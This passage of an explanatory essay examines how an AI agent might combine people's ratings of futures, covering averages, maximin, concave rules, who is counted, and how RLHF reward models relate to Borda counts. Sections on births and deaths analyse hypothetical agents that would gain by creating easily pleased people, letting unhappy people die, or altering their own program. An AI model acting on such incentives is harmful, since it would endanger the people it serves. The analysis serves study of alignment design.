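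The minority can do even worse if people misreport their preferences. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal to its own true vector. Feffer and colleagues find that the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of definite reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. When the minority is 30 per cent of people, it reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector, and the majority cancels the effect by tilting its own report about 25 degrees the other way.

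An equilibrium exists only when the angle between the true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(m ÷ (1 − m)), where m is the minority's share. The limit is about 155 degrees for a 30 per cent minority and 125 degrees for a 45 per cent minority. Beyond it, at least one group always has a reason to change its report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group need not conspire if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Real groups are less uniform than those in the model, which doesn't show how much this would weaken the result.

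Taking the median of each number in the vectors does not help the minority, because the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Random dictatorship instead picks one person by lot and uses her preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance of getting its way. But critics cited by Feffer and colleagues think this leaves too much to chance. A single draw would be especially harsh if it settled everything a powerful AI did from then on.

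The forum post examines a softer version, similar to one proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a delegate for each person bargains over what the AI should do. If the delegates can't agree, the AI follows the wishes of one person chosen at random, so the majority has a reason to compromise even with small groups. This scheme rewards malice. If Bill wants everyone else to suffer, the others will concede a lot to stop his delegate from holding out for that, and the worse his wish is, the more they will concede. Allowing only plans that leave nobody worse off would remove Bill's threat, but with billions of people no such plan exists. Under an equal average, Bill's wish counts for at most one point.

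### Helping whoever rates lowest

A different way to protect minorities is to change how the agent combines the ratings. Hibbard takes up the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that economic inequalities should benefit the least well-off. Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Hibbard turns this into equation 7.14, which replaces the average with the lowest rating:

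u = min u_d

The agent then maximises the lowest rating, a rule known as maximin. It picks Q over P because the lowest rating is 0.55 in Q and 0.1 in P.

Some people use the veil of ignorance to defend maximin, but Harsanyi used it to defend averages. Someone with an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Cara has an expected rating of 0.60 in P and 0.55 in Q, and would choose P unless she is very cautious.

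Maximin ignores everyone except the worst-off person. If the agent can raise Cara from 0.10 to 0.11 by lowering everybody else from 0.9 to 0.12, it will. Hibbard thinks this rule is politically unrealistic, because even the most progressive societies help people who aren't the worst off.

Maximin also works badly when nothing can satisfy someone. Suppose Erin rates every future at 0.01, and nobody else ever rates one that low. Under the average she has no influence, but under maximin every future scores 0.01 and the agent has no reason to choose between them. The usual fix is to compare the second-lowest ratings when the lowest are tied. But if Erin rates one future at 0.011, there is no tie, and she alone decides. Hibbard also abandons equation 7.14 because of a problem with people who die.

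### The concave average

As a compromise, Hibbard applies a function f to each rating before averaging, as he had already done in 2012. In equation 7.15,

u = Σ f(u_d) ÷ |D|,

the function f always rises but becomes less steep as ratings increase. He compares its effect to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare. He does not say which function to use, only that it determines how much protection minorities get. In 2019 he also offered it as a response to "evil human intentions", in the same article that calls it a hack.

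The square root is a simple example. On P and Q it gives

P: (√0.9 + √0.8 + √0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.720

Q: √0.55 = 0.742

so the agent now picks Q. Near their ratings of P, a small gain for Cara counts three times as much as the same gain for Ann. Everybody's ratings go through the same function, but those who rate a future low have more influence over it.

For this reason, the transformation requires more of the common scale than a plain average does. If Dev adds 0.1 to all his ratings, the plain average still ranks the futures in the same order, because the ranking depends only on the gaps between each person's ratings. With square roots, it also depends on how high the ratings are, so someone whose ratings run from 0 to 0.2 has over four times as much influence as someone whose ratings run from 0.8 to 1. The extra influence is right if the first person's life is going badly, but not if she just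 uses low numbers.

The square root belongs to a family of rules that runs from the average to maximin. One standard form maximises the sum of

u_d^(1 − k) ÷ (1 − k),

where a larger k means more concern for people with low ratings. Setting k to 0 gives the plain average, and 0.5 gives the square-root rule. As k approaches 1, the rule becomes equivalent to multiplying the ratings together, and as k grows without limit it approaches maximin. The agent switches from P to Q when k passes about 0.32. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) also proposes a family of objectives between these extremes, for measuring whether algorithms treat people fairly. Such families make the choice explicit, but somebody still has to pick a value.

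The curve gives small minorities only limited protection, because a majority's tiny gains can still outweigh the losses of a small enough minority. The earlier arrangement raises a majority from 0.6 to 0.65 and lowers a minority to 0.2. The plain average accepts it if the minority is smaller than 11.1 per cent of the population. The square-root rule lowers that limit to 8.8 per cent, and multiplying the ratings lowers it to 6.8 per cent.

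In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe an AI that tries to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they may have. Power is measured in bits, so someone with a free choice between two outcomes has one bit and someone with no choice has none. A person with w bits contributes −2^(−w) to the total. Heitzig and Potham say they made this function concave to discourage the AI from concentrating power in a few hands. They chose this formula so that the AI cannot justify taking away a person's last choice by giving more power to someone else who already has at least one bit.

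The protection works for two people. If each has one bit, the total is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If one drops to zero bits, her contribution alone is −1, so the total stays below −1 however much power the other gains. But the protection fails when two people gain and one loses. Three people with one bit each have a total of −1.5. If one of them loses her bit and the other two rise to ten bits each, the total improves to about −1.002.

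### When everybody prefers the gamble

A concave average can also go against what everyone wants, even when there is no inequality. Suppose the agent can either guarantee everybody a future they rate at 0.5 or toss a coin that gives everybody 1 on heads and 0.04 on tails. The toss has an expected rating of 0.52, so if people judge gambles by expected rating, they all prefer it. But under the square-root rule, the toss scores (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6 and the safe future scores √0.5 = 0.707, so the agent refuses the gamble.

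In the earlier example of Ann and Ben's coin toss, a square-root rule also overruled a unanimous preference, but it reduced inequality there, and here there is none to reduce. The curve makes the agent averse to risk as well as to inequality, because the agent takes the square root of each possible rating before calculating the expected value.

The next table compares the rules for three people, with the preferred option in bold.

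| Rule | P | Q | Coin toss for all | Sure 0.5 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **0.600** | 0.550 | **0.520** | 0.500 |
| Mean of square roots | 0.720 | **0.742** | 0.600 | **0.707** |
| Product | 0.072 | **0.166** | **0.500** | 0.125 |
| Maximin | 0.100 | **0.550** | **0.520** | 0.500 |

The product favours the gamble by a wide margin, which is a reason for caution. When outcomes are certain, multiplying ratings ranks futures the same way as adding their logarithms. But an agent that maximises the expected product favours gambles in which everybody wins or loses together, and this preference grows with the number of people. An agent that maximises the expected sum of logarithms would refuse this gamble.

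A defender of the concave average could reply that the example assumes too much, because Hibbard's evaluators rate futures and never say which gambles they would accept. If most people would refuse an even chance of a future they rate at 0.04, the square-root rule serves them better than the plain average does. But that would be a coincidence, since Hibbard introduced the curve to help dissatisfied people, and there is no reason to expect the same curve to be right for both risk and inequality.

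The designers could instead work out each person's expected rating first and then take square roots. The gamble then scores √0.52 = 0.721, which is higher than the safe future's score. But this agent may not stick to its plans. In Diamond's example, Ann and Ben want the same thing, and the agent prefers tossing a coin for it to giving it to Ann. Once the coin has come up for Ann, the agent faces the same choice again and would rather toss again. Harsanyi's independence condition rules out this kind of behaviour.

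Another repair is to average the square roots within each possible outcome, square the result, and only then take the expected value. Heads is then worth 1 and tails 0.04, so the agent accepts the gamble. It still prefers Q to P, by 0.55 to about 0.52. The drawback is that a decision can depend on the ratings of people it does not affect. Suppose only Ann faces the choice between the coin toss and a sure 0.5, and Ben's rating is the same either way. The agent lets her gamble if Ben is at 0 and refuses if he is at 1.

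### Do people prefer sums or products?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule matches people's own judgments. They compared the sum of everyone's benefits with the Nash product, a rule from bargaining theory that multiplies the benefits together. The choice of unit does not affect how the product ranks futures. Doubling all of Cara's ratings doubles the product for both P and Q, so their order stays the same. The zero point does matter, though, and anyone who rates a future at exactly 0 reduces its product to 0.

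Participants imagined that a local health department wanted their views on three proposals, each of which would affect three equally large groups. In some questions the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit, and in others they cut waiting or travel times or lengthened people's lives. One question involved these savings in dollars:

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
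|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. Participants had to pick "the best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts. One type of chart showed the sum as the area of bars, and another showed the product as the volume of a box.

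When the two rules disagreed, most responses matched the product. Without charts, 116 of 216 responses matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and 63 were for the option that neither rule favoured. With charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 matched the product, even when participants saw only the chart designed to show the sum. The product also fit the responses better than maximin and a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

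The results without charts are less reliable, because participants seem to have found the task hard. When both rules favoured the same option, only 56 of 132 responses without charts (42 per cent) matched it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. With charts, between 64 and 76 per cent matched it. All the participants were adults in the United States.

Earlier experiments, which Moore and colleagues review, also suggest that people dislike extreme rules. Frohlich and colleagues, and later Bruner, found that participants preferred maximising the total to maximising the lowest share. Other studies found that people care about inequality as well as the total. In a 1993 bargaining experiment, Binmore and colleagues found it harder to steer participants towards the outcome with the highest sum than towards others.

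The implications of these findings for an agent that combines ratings are less clear. The word "compromise" may have nudged participants towards an even split. More importantly, they were dividing dollars, days and years, not ratings. Someone who adds up welfare could also choose the third proposal, if she thinks that a person's first $50 of savings helps more than the next $50. If welfare rises with the logarithm of the benefit, the sum of welfare and the product of benefits always give the same ranking. Hibbard's evaluators can already allow for such diminishing returns when they rate a future, so applying a product or a concave function to their ratings might count them twice. A clearer test would be to tell people how each person affected had rated the possible futures, then have them choose between those futures.

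The choice of rule matters more in some settings than in others. In the questions that Moore and colleagues built from random numbers between 1 and 101, the sum and the product were highest for different options about 17 per cent of the time. This happened in only 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7 per cent) from the Moral Machine. An agent that searches a vast range of futures for the highest score could meet such conflicts more often, because it may find futures that greatly benefit most people at the expense of a few.

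## Who is counted: births, deaths, copies and exclusions

Every rule for combining ratings needs a list of evaluators, and changing the list can change the result even if every rating stays the same. With Ann, Ben and Cara on the list, future P averages 0.60 and future Q averages 0.55, so the agent brings about P. If the designers leave Ben off, P's average falls to 0.50, below Q's, and the agent brings about Q.

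Averaging can't settle whose evaluations to count, because the result depends on who is included. Hibbard has the designers compile an explicit list of the humans alive when the acting agent starts. This is a moral choice, and it excludes many beings the agent will affect. The agent can also influence who is born and who dies, so a badly chosen rule for who counts may reward it for changing the list.

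### Children, future people and animals

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, according to Baum. Hibbard's design counts them, but models of their parents or guardians do the rating. A widow with three small children therefore supplies four ratings. The rule works as intended if she judges each child's future separately, but if she gives her own opinion four times, she has four times the influence of a childless neighbour. Baum also warns that leaving out the young could bias the result, since they are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people, for example. Ratings by parents don't remove that bias.

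People who are not yet born are not on the list and have no guardian. Hibbard's agent gives the distant future almost full weight, but it evaluates that future using living people's opinions. Suppose a mine would benefit people now and poison the land of a much larger population in two centuries. The agent would dig the mine unless the living dislike the later damage enough to outweigh their own gain. How much they dislike it may depend on how the agent asks. In 41 studies that Baum cites, estimates of people's discount rates ranged from slightly below zero (caring more about the future than the present) to infinity (not caring about the future at all).

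Designers could appoint proxies to submit evaluations on behalf of future people. They would then have to decide how much weight to give the proxies, because the number of future people depends partly on what the agent does.

Animals raise the same problem in the present. Baum points out that robots already manage livestock on some farms. If these robots learn their values only from people, they may continue the existing cruelty, or worsen it if managers' callousness replaces farmhands' empathy. But animals can't answer questionnaires, and inferring their values from behaviour or brain scans requires sweeping assumptions.

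Even with good proxies, the result depends on how much an animal counts. Suppose better housing for 500 hens would lower the ratings of 1,000 customers by 0.01 each, even after including any pity they feel for the hens, and a proxy judges that it would raise each hen's rating by 0.5. If only people count, the agent does not build the housing. The customers lose 10 points in total and the hens gain 250, so the agent builds it only if a hen counts for more than a twenty-fifth of a person.

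### When the agent can add people

Suppose the agent counted everyone alive in the future it was rating. It could then raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. Adding seven people who rate everything at 1 to Ann, Ben and Cara raises the average of P from 0.60 to (1.8 + 7) ÷ 10 = 0.88. The agent could even let the original three people's ratings fall to 0, and the average would be 0.70, still above the original 0.60.

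The newcomers could be artificial minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes minds whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. Given enough hardware, such minds could multiply far faster than humans.

Using the total instead of the average makes the problem worse in one respect, because a newcomer raises the total if her rating is above 0, but raises the average only if her rating is above the average. An agent that maximised the total would prefer a thousand people with ratings of 0.01, which add up to 10, to Ann, Ben and Cara, whose ratings add up to 1.8. This is the difference between average and total utilitarianism. It matters only when the number of people can change, because the two rules rank futures the same way for a fixed list of people.

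Harsanyi's theorem does not help choose between them, since it assumes a fixed population. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* was edited to state this assumption after a commenter pointed it out. Its author also warned that counting a changing population would give people, and perhaps the AI, reasons to create, destroy and modify others.

Hibbard's fixed list removes the incentive to create easily pleased people, but if the designers never update it, everyone on it will eventually be dead. He suggests that at each step the current members could decide by consensus who counts as human and so belongs on the next list. They could then admit beings "created by novel means".

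He does not say what consensus means. If it means unanimity, any one of eight billion people could keep every newborn off the list. If a majority is enough, it could exclude a minority's children, or expel the minority itself, because the members redraw the whole list each time. The members might also refuse to admit technologically enhanced people. Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies.

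Updating the list also brings back the original incentive if the agent can foresee the updates. Hibbard's later design, which learns to predict the value of its own actions, therefore includes a filter that compares how people before an action and people after it rate the same events. In the strictest version, the action scores 0 if the later people ever give higher ratings.

This filter can reject harmless actions. Suppose today's members rate a new city at 0.60, and the members thirty years later rate it at 0.65 because they include people who grew up there and love it. The filter treats this the same as a plan to breed contented citizens, so building the city scores 0. Hibbard's two looser versions let lower ratings at some times offset higher ratings at others, but they would also reject the city if later ratings were never lower than today's.

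### When the agent can remove people

Suppose people leave the average when they die, and the agent takes this into account. In future P, Ann's 0.9, Ben's 0.8 and Cara's 0.1 average 0.60. If Cara dies, the average rises to (0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.85. Ben's 0.8 would then be below average, so his death would raise it again, to 0.9.

The survivors' grief may remove the incentive. If the average is m and the person who dies has a rating of r, the agent gains only if the survivors' ratings fall by a total of less than m − r, which is 0.5 for Cara. In a large population, the distress of a few friends, or public alarm, could exceed this limit. The people most at risk are therefore unhappy people whom few would miss.

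Hibbard considers removing people only after they have died, with the agent always planning as if the list would stay the same. The agent would then have no reason to kill Cara. But its program would keep replacing the average it was trying to maximise. Hibbard worries about any design in which an agent's program works against its current goal, because the agent may try to change the program.

He prefers to keep the dead on the list with a score of 0. If the agent expects Cara to score 0 after her death, killing her lowers the average of P from 0.60 to about 0.57. But the agent uses the values people hold now, so Cara is still alive when she rates futures in which she will be dead, and the rule gives her a 0 only after she dies.

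Whether the 0 comes from the rule or from Cara herself, her death lowers the total only slightly if her life is going badly. Suppose she needs a medicine that would otherwise raise Ann's and Ben's ratings by 0.06 each. Letting her die changes the total from 1.80 to 0.96 + 0.86 + 0 = 1.82, so the agent gives the medicine to Ann and Ben. A concave average protects her better. If the agent adds the square roots of the ratings, the total is about 2.16 with Cara alive and 1.91 with her dead.

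Maximin, which scores each future by its lowest rating, works poorly after a death. If Cara is dead and scores 0, the lowest rating in every future is 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. If the agent keeps her last rating of 0.1, no future can score above 0.1. Dropping her from the list would raise the lowest rating in P from 0.1 to 0.8, which gives the agent a reason to kill her. Raising her score after death would give it a similar reason. Under an average, a dead person's 0 lowers every future's score by the same amount, so the agent can still choose between them. This is one of Hibbard's reasons for preferring the concave average.

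### Copies and artificial evaluators

Baum argues that if AI systems came to deserve standing, excluding them merely because they would outvote humans would resemble apartheid in South Africa. But including them might give them control of every decision. He cites a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy never to build AI systems that deserve standing, and objects that this may rule out some of the most capable and useful systems.

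Equal weighting makes the decision to admit an artificial mind especially important, because nothing in the average reduces that mind's influence once it is included. Shulman and Bostrom note that methods for giving everyone an equal say, such as variance normalisation, may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind.

*Ideas wanted*, a forum post about copied human minds, asks what happens to "one person, one vote" when software can copy a person repeatedly. If Cara copies herself once and both versions count fully, the four ratings of P average 0.475. Q's average stays at 0.55, so the agent switches to Q.

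Dividing one vote among the copies would remove this advantage. But Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Two copies that have lived apart for twenty years could disagree about almost everything, and each might reasonably demand a full vote. If the rules give each copy a full vote after a waiting period, anyone who wants more influence can make copies and wait.

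*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) sets a stricter requirement for online voting systems. Each real, natural person gets one vote and loses it only through death or permanent incapacity. This would exclude fake identities, software copies and all AI systems, regardless of their mental lives. It would also exclude permanently incapacitated people, whom Hibbard could count through a guardian.

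### How people can bias the average

Like the agent, people can have reasons to change the list of who is counted. Baum (2024) classifies the ways people can manipulate the values an AI system takes from society, separating decisions about the system's design from actions that affect it in use.

| | In design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
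| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change to how the system combines values as a change to its design, even if a hacker makes it. His definition of manipulation covers any action that shifts society's combined values in the direction the actor wants, so it includes teaching ethics, which he thinks is usually good.

In Baum's main example of killing rivals, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first builds a very powerful system that counts the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first country, so the system follows the values of the survivors. Baum adds that an attacker might miscalculate and destroy itself too. Governments, for example, considered nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter.

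Hibbard's score of 0 for the dead would not stop attackers from getting the outcome they want. Suppose Cara's allies kill Ann and Ben after the agent starts. Ann and Ben then score 0 in every future, so P averages 0.03 and Q averages 0.18, and the agent now chooses Q. The agent would have a reason to prevent the killings, because they lower the average. But it could do nothing about killings that happened before the designers compiled the list. Keeping the last ratings of the dead would remove the attackers' advantage, but the dead would eventually outnumber the living.

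Past killings have changed who can be counted. Baum argues that humanity's combined values might be noticeably different if not for the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations. Averaging over everyone now alive takes the results of that violence as given.

People can also change who counts without killing anyone. Members of the Ku Klux Klan used violence to keep Black Americans from voting, and governments have sterilised members of groups whose numbers they wanted to limit. In Hibbard's design, anyone who refuses to be modelled loses direct influence, so frightening people into refusing would have a similar effect.

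If AI systems have standing, someone could mass-produce them by copying software onto new hardware. If eight billion humans are counted, slightly more than eight billion identical copies would form a majority. A rival might not need to build copies, since one cyberattack could change the values of all the existing ones. Baum suggests that this vulnerability might be a reason to deny such systems standing.

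Designers can manipulate the design in a way that looks respectable. They could survey several defensible rules for standing, predict the result of each and pick the one that favours them. There are also serious arguments for some exclusions. In an earlier paper, Baum considers leaving out violent psychopaths, much as some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting, but notes that ideas about who is mad have changed greatly over time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what they exclude, who made the rule and whether it silences some groups more than others. Publishing these details would make a self-serving rule easier to spot, though readers would still need some idea of what a fair rule looks like.

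### Can the average judge its own list?

Baum gives three possible grounds for calling a manipulation bad. Society may oppose it through its existing process for making collective decisions. The manipulation may worsen the rules for standing, measurement or aggregation, or it may be wrong under an ethical theory that does not depend on collective decisions.

The example of killing rivals shows why Baum thinks the third ground is necessary. If the rule is to count all living adults, killing some of them does not make the rule worse, because the dead no longer qualify. A democratic society's laws against murder would supply the first ground, but an authoritarian country may have no laws that came from a collective process. Baum concludes that the standard for judging manipulation must come from outside society's combined values, because that standard helps determine what those values are.

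His argument works for the choice of the first list. Suppose 40 people kill the 60 who oppose them. The original 100 would, on average, have condemned the killings, while the survivors may all approve, so something other than the averages has to determine which group counts.

Once a list exists, however, later manipulation can receive a low average rating. Suppose the agent asks all 100 people about the killings in advance. If every victim rates them at 0, the average cannot exceed 0.40, even if every attacker rates them at 1. The agent will try to prevent the killings if peace has a higher average. This is an application of Baum's first ground, and it needs no ethical theory beyond whatever justified counting the 100 people.

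Designers may find that several reasonable lists of whose evaluations to count give the same answer. If genocide gets a low average rating whether or not the list includes children, future people and animals, designers can condemn it without choosing between those lists. They would still need a reason to reject a list of only the killers, who might rate it highly.

Political theorists have had a similar argument about democracy. F. G. Whelan claimed that democratic theory cannot settle who belongs to "the people", because voting presupposes a group of voters. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that democracy can be an ideal as well as a method of making decisions, so the reasons for holding a vote may determine who should take part, even though a vote can't. He suggests the all-affected principle, under which everyone relevantly affected by a decision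 should have some influence over it. In his example, Americans vote to hold a nuclear test whose fallout will reach only Mexicans, who have no say even if the vote follows every rule.

Baum's conclusion is still correct under this reply, but it is less troubling. The standard for whom to count does come from outside the average, but it may come from the same reasons that led designers to average people's values, including the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Designers who accept that principle need not adopt a rival theory, such as maximising happiness, to decide whom to count. A rival theory would raise the same question, since they would have to decide whose happiness matters.

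The reasons for averaging may still support more than one list of people to count. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes two alternatives to the all-affected principle. One counts everyone subject to a decision, and the other counts people who share national, social or cultural ties. Arrhenius notes that Swedish rules on nuclear plants could affect people in nearby Copenhagen without binding them. Those people would count under the all-affected principle, but not if only people subject to Swedish law counted.

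For an agent that can affect the whole world, the all-affected principle gives little support to Hibbard's list. The principle would probably include future people, and animals too if their interests matter. But the agent can't safely apply it, because the agent's own actions determine whom it affects. If it did, it would again be taking its list from the future, and could gain by creating people who are easy to please. Arrhenius's distinction suggests letting the designers use the principle to judge and revise the list, while the agent treats the list as fixed whenever it compares futures.

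## What pooled human feedback averages in practice

Hibbard's evaluators give each future a number. The people who help train language models usually pick the better of two responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The fitted scores are not, in general, averages of how good these people think each response is, and a response with a much lower average rating can get the higher score.

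### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response y has a score r(y), and the probability that an evaluator picks y over z is

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)).

Developers choose the scores that minimise a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

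Each term in the loss is small when the winner's score is far above the loser's and large when the winner's score is far below. If A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's, because σ(0.41) is 0.6.

The formula has one score per response, so it treats all the evaluators as one person whose choices vary. Sixty people who always pick A and forty who always pick B produce the same data as a hundred people who each pick A 60 per cent of the time.

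### How a mild preference can beat a strong one

Suppose 60 per cent of evaluators rate response A at 0.55 and response B at 0.50, and the other 40 per cent rate A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. If people always choose the response they rate higher, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score. But A's mean rating is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37, and B's is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, so an agent that averaged ratings would choose B.

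The next stage of training can widen the gap. In theory, the trained model's probability of giving a response is its original probability times e^(k × r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number k is larger when developers let the model move further from its starting point. A model that starts out equally likely to give A or B gives A 60 per cent of the time when k is 1, and 98 per cent when k is 10.

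The problem is smaller when evaluators choose less consistently. Suppose each one picks A with probability σ(β × (her rating of A − her rating of B)), where β measures how reliably choices follow ratings. At β = 10, the 60 per cent with a mild preference for A pick it only 62 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent pick B almost every time. A then wins only 37 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. A wins more than half of comparisons only when β is above about 32.

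How consistently people choose therefore indicates how much they care, but only if β is the same for everyone. If it varies, a careful evaluator with a mild preference would seem to care a lot, and a careless one with strong views would seem indifferent. This is the old problem of putting different people's preferences on a common scale, measured here by consistency.

Even when β is the same for everyone, the standard fit undercounts strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that, for one standard kind of data, this fit weights each person's preferences by how variable her choices are, so people who always choose the same way count least. In their example, 70 per cent of users prefer one option by one unit and 30 per cent prefer the other by M units. The first option gets the higher fitted score however large M becomes.

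### The fitted ranking is a Borda count

If the scores are not averages of ratings, what are they? When each response can have any score at all, they rank responses by the Borda rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random evaluator prefers it to a random rival:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y beats z).

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes unlimited data. At the lowest loss, a small change in r(y) must make no difference. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

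average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left-hand side is y's Borda score. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and always increases with r(y). So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

Borda scores depend on which options the evaluators compare, so adding options can reverse the ranking of A and B even if nobody changes their ratings of either. Suppose evaluators always choose what they rate higher, and we add C, a copy of B that everyone rates 0.01 lower, to the earlier example of A and B. A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda score is 0.60. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, so it scores 0.70 and ranks first. If we also add a slightly worse copy of A, then A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.60, so A ranks first again.

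Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can skew the pooled result. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, correct for this by giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. Their method requires designers to choose a measure of how similar two responses are.

The Borda count favours responses that do reasonably well against most rivals. This can help a compromise that few people mind, but critics say it also rewards blandness.

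### Why comparisons cannot reveal the average

No formula for fitting scores can solve this problem, because the comparisons don't show which option has the higher mean rating. Suppose the earlier example were reversed, so that 60 per cent of evaluators rate A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, while 40 per cent rate A at 0.50 and B at 0.55. A still wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so the comparison data are the same as before, but A now has the higher mean, 0.74 to 0.28. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises when choices are noisy, unless the probability of choosing A rises linearly with the difference in ratings.

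Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where that ratio is largest. A policy here is a rule for how often to give each response. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everybody has the same β.

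The lower bound comes from a population in which a minority has strong preferences. For example, let β be 10, and suppose that 19.7 per cent of evaluators rate one response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else rates that response at 0 and all others at 0.05. The minority chooses more consistently but the majority is larger, and these effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits evenly. The minority's favourite has a mean rating of about 0.197, and every other response has a mean of about 0.040. A method that sees one comparison per person can only guess which response is the favourite. If there are many responses, it will nearly always pick one whose mean is about 4.9 times lower than the favourite's.

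In the worst case of this kind, the ratio is

D = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 5.0 when β is 10. Gölz and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback with Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without fitting a score to each response.

| Method | Distortion if the model may change freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to its starting point |
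|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | At least about β for large β, and at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

The last cell matters most for language models, because developers usually keep them close to their starting point. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses, E, F and G. One evaluator in a thousand rates F at 1 and the others at 0. The rest rate E at 0.1, F at 0 and G at 1. G also turns up in comparisons 2,000 times as often as E or F, so E and F almost always face G and almost always lose. Because of the small minority who favour F, it beats G in about 0.10 per cent of their comparisons, while E beats G in only 0.06 per cent, so F gets a higher score than E.

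This matters only if the model can't switch to giving G, for example because it almost never gave G before training and has to stay close to its starting point. It is then effectively choosing between E and F, and training pushes it towards F, even though F's average rating is 0.001 and E's is 0.1. Comparisons between E and F would have revealed the mistake, but they were too rare to affect the fit.

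These worst cases don't measure how much a typical model loses, but they show that the choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of evaluators. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and some patterns of uneven sampling allow unlimited distortion.

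### When the scores reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for all responses, so raising one score changes others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model, in which a score is a weighted sum of features, can rank one response above another even though every evaluator prefers the second.

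In a small example built the same way, two thirds of evaluators value a response at its first feature plus three times its second, and the other third value it at minus its first feature. Everyone always chooses the response they value more.

| Response | Features | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| K | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
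| L | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers M to L, but the best-fitting weights are about 0.34 and 0.19, which put L above M. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and the options in those pairs differ far more in their features, so those pairs largely determine the weights. Since L and M are almost identical, ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss, and the weights needed to do so would fit the other pairs worse.

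Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect value in the original proof, but it can be corrected and the theorem stands. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the problem persists when the score comes from a more flexible model, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of any fixed width with suitable limits on its parameters.

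In the example, the reversal leaves each evaluator barely worse off. The theorems show that the usual method isn't guaranteed to avoid reversals, but not that reversals are common or make evaluators much worse off. Unanimity is also rare when there are many evaluators.

There are several ways to restore the guarantee. Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each step, the rule considers only the responses that a linear model can rank next without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They recover unanimity for linear models in an idealised case where the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction, but the scores can still contradict a consistent set of majority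 preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues allow small departures from the linear formula while fitting it, then keep only the linear part. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this produced 16.12 per cent fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than the standard fit.

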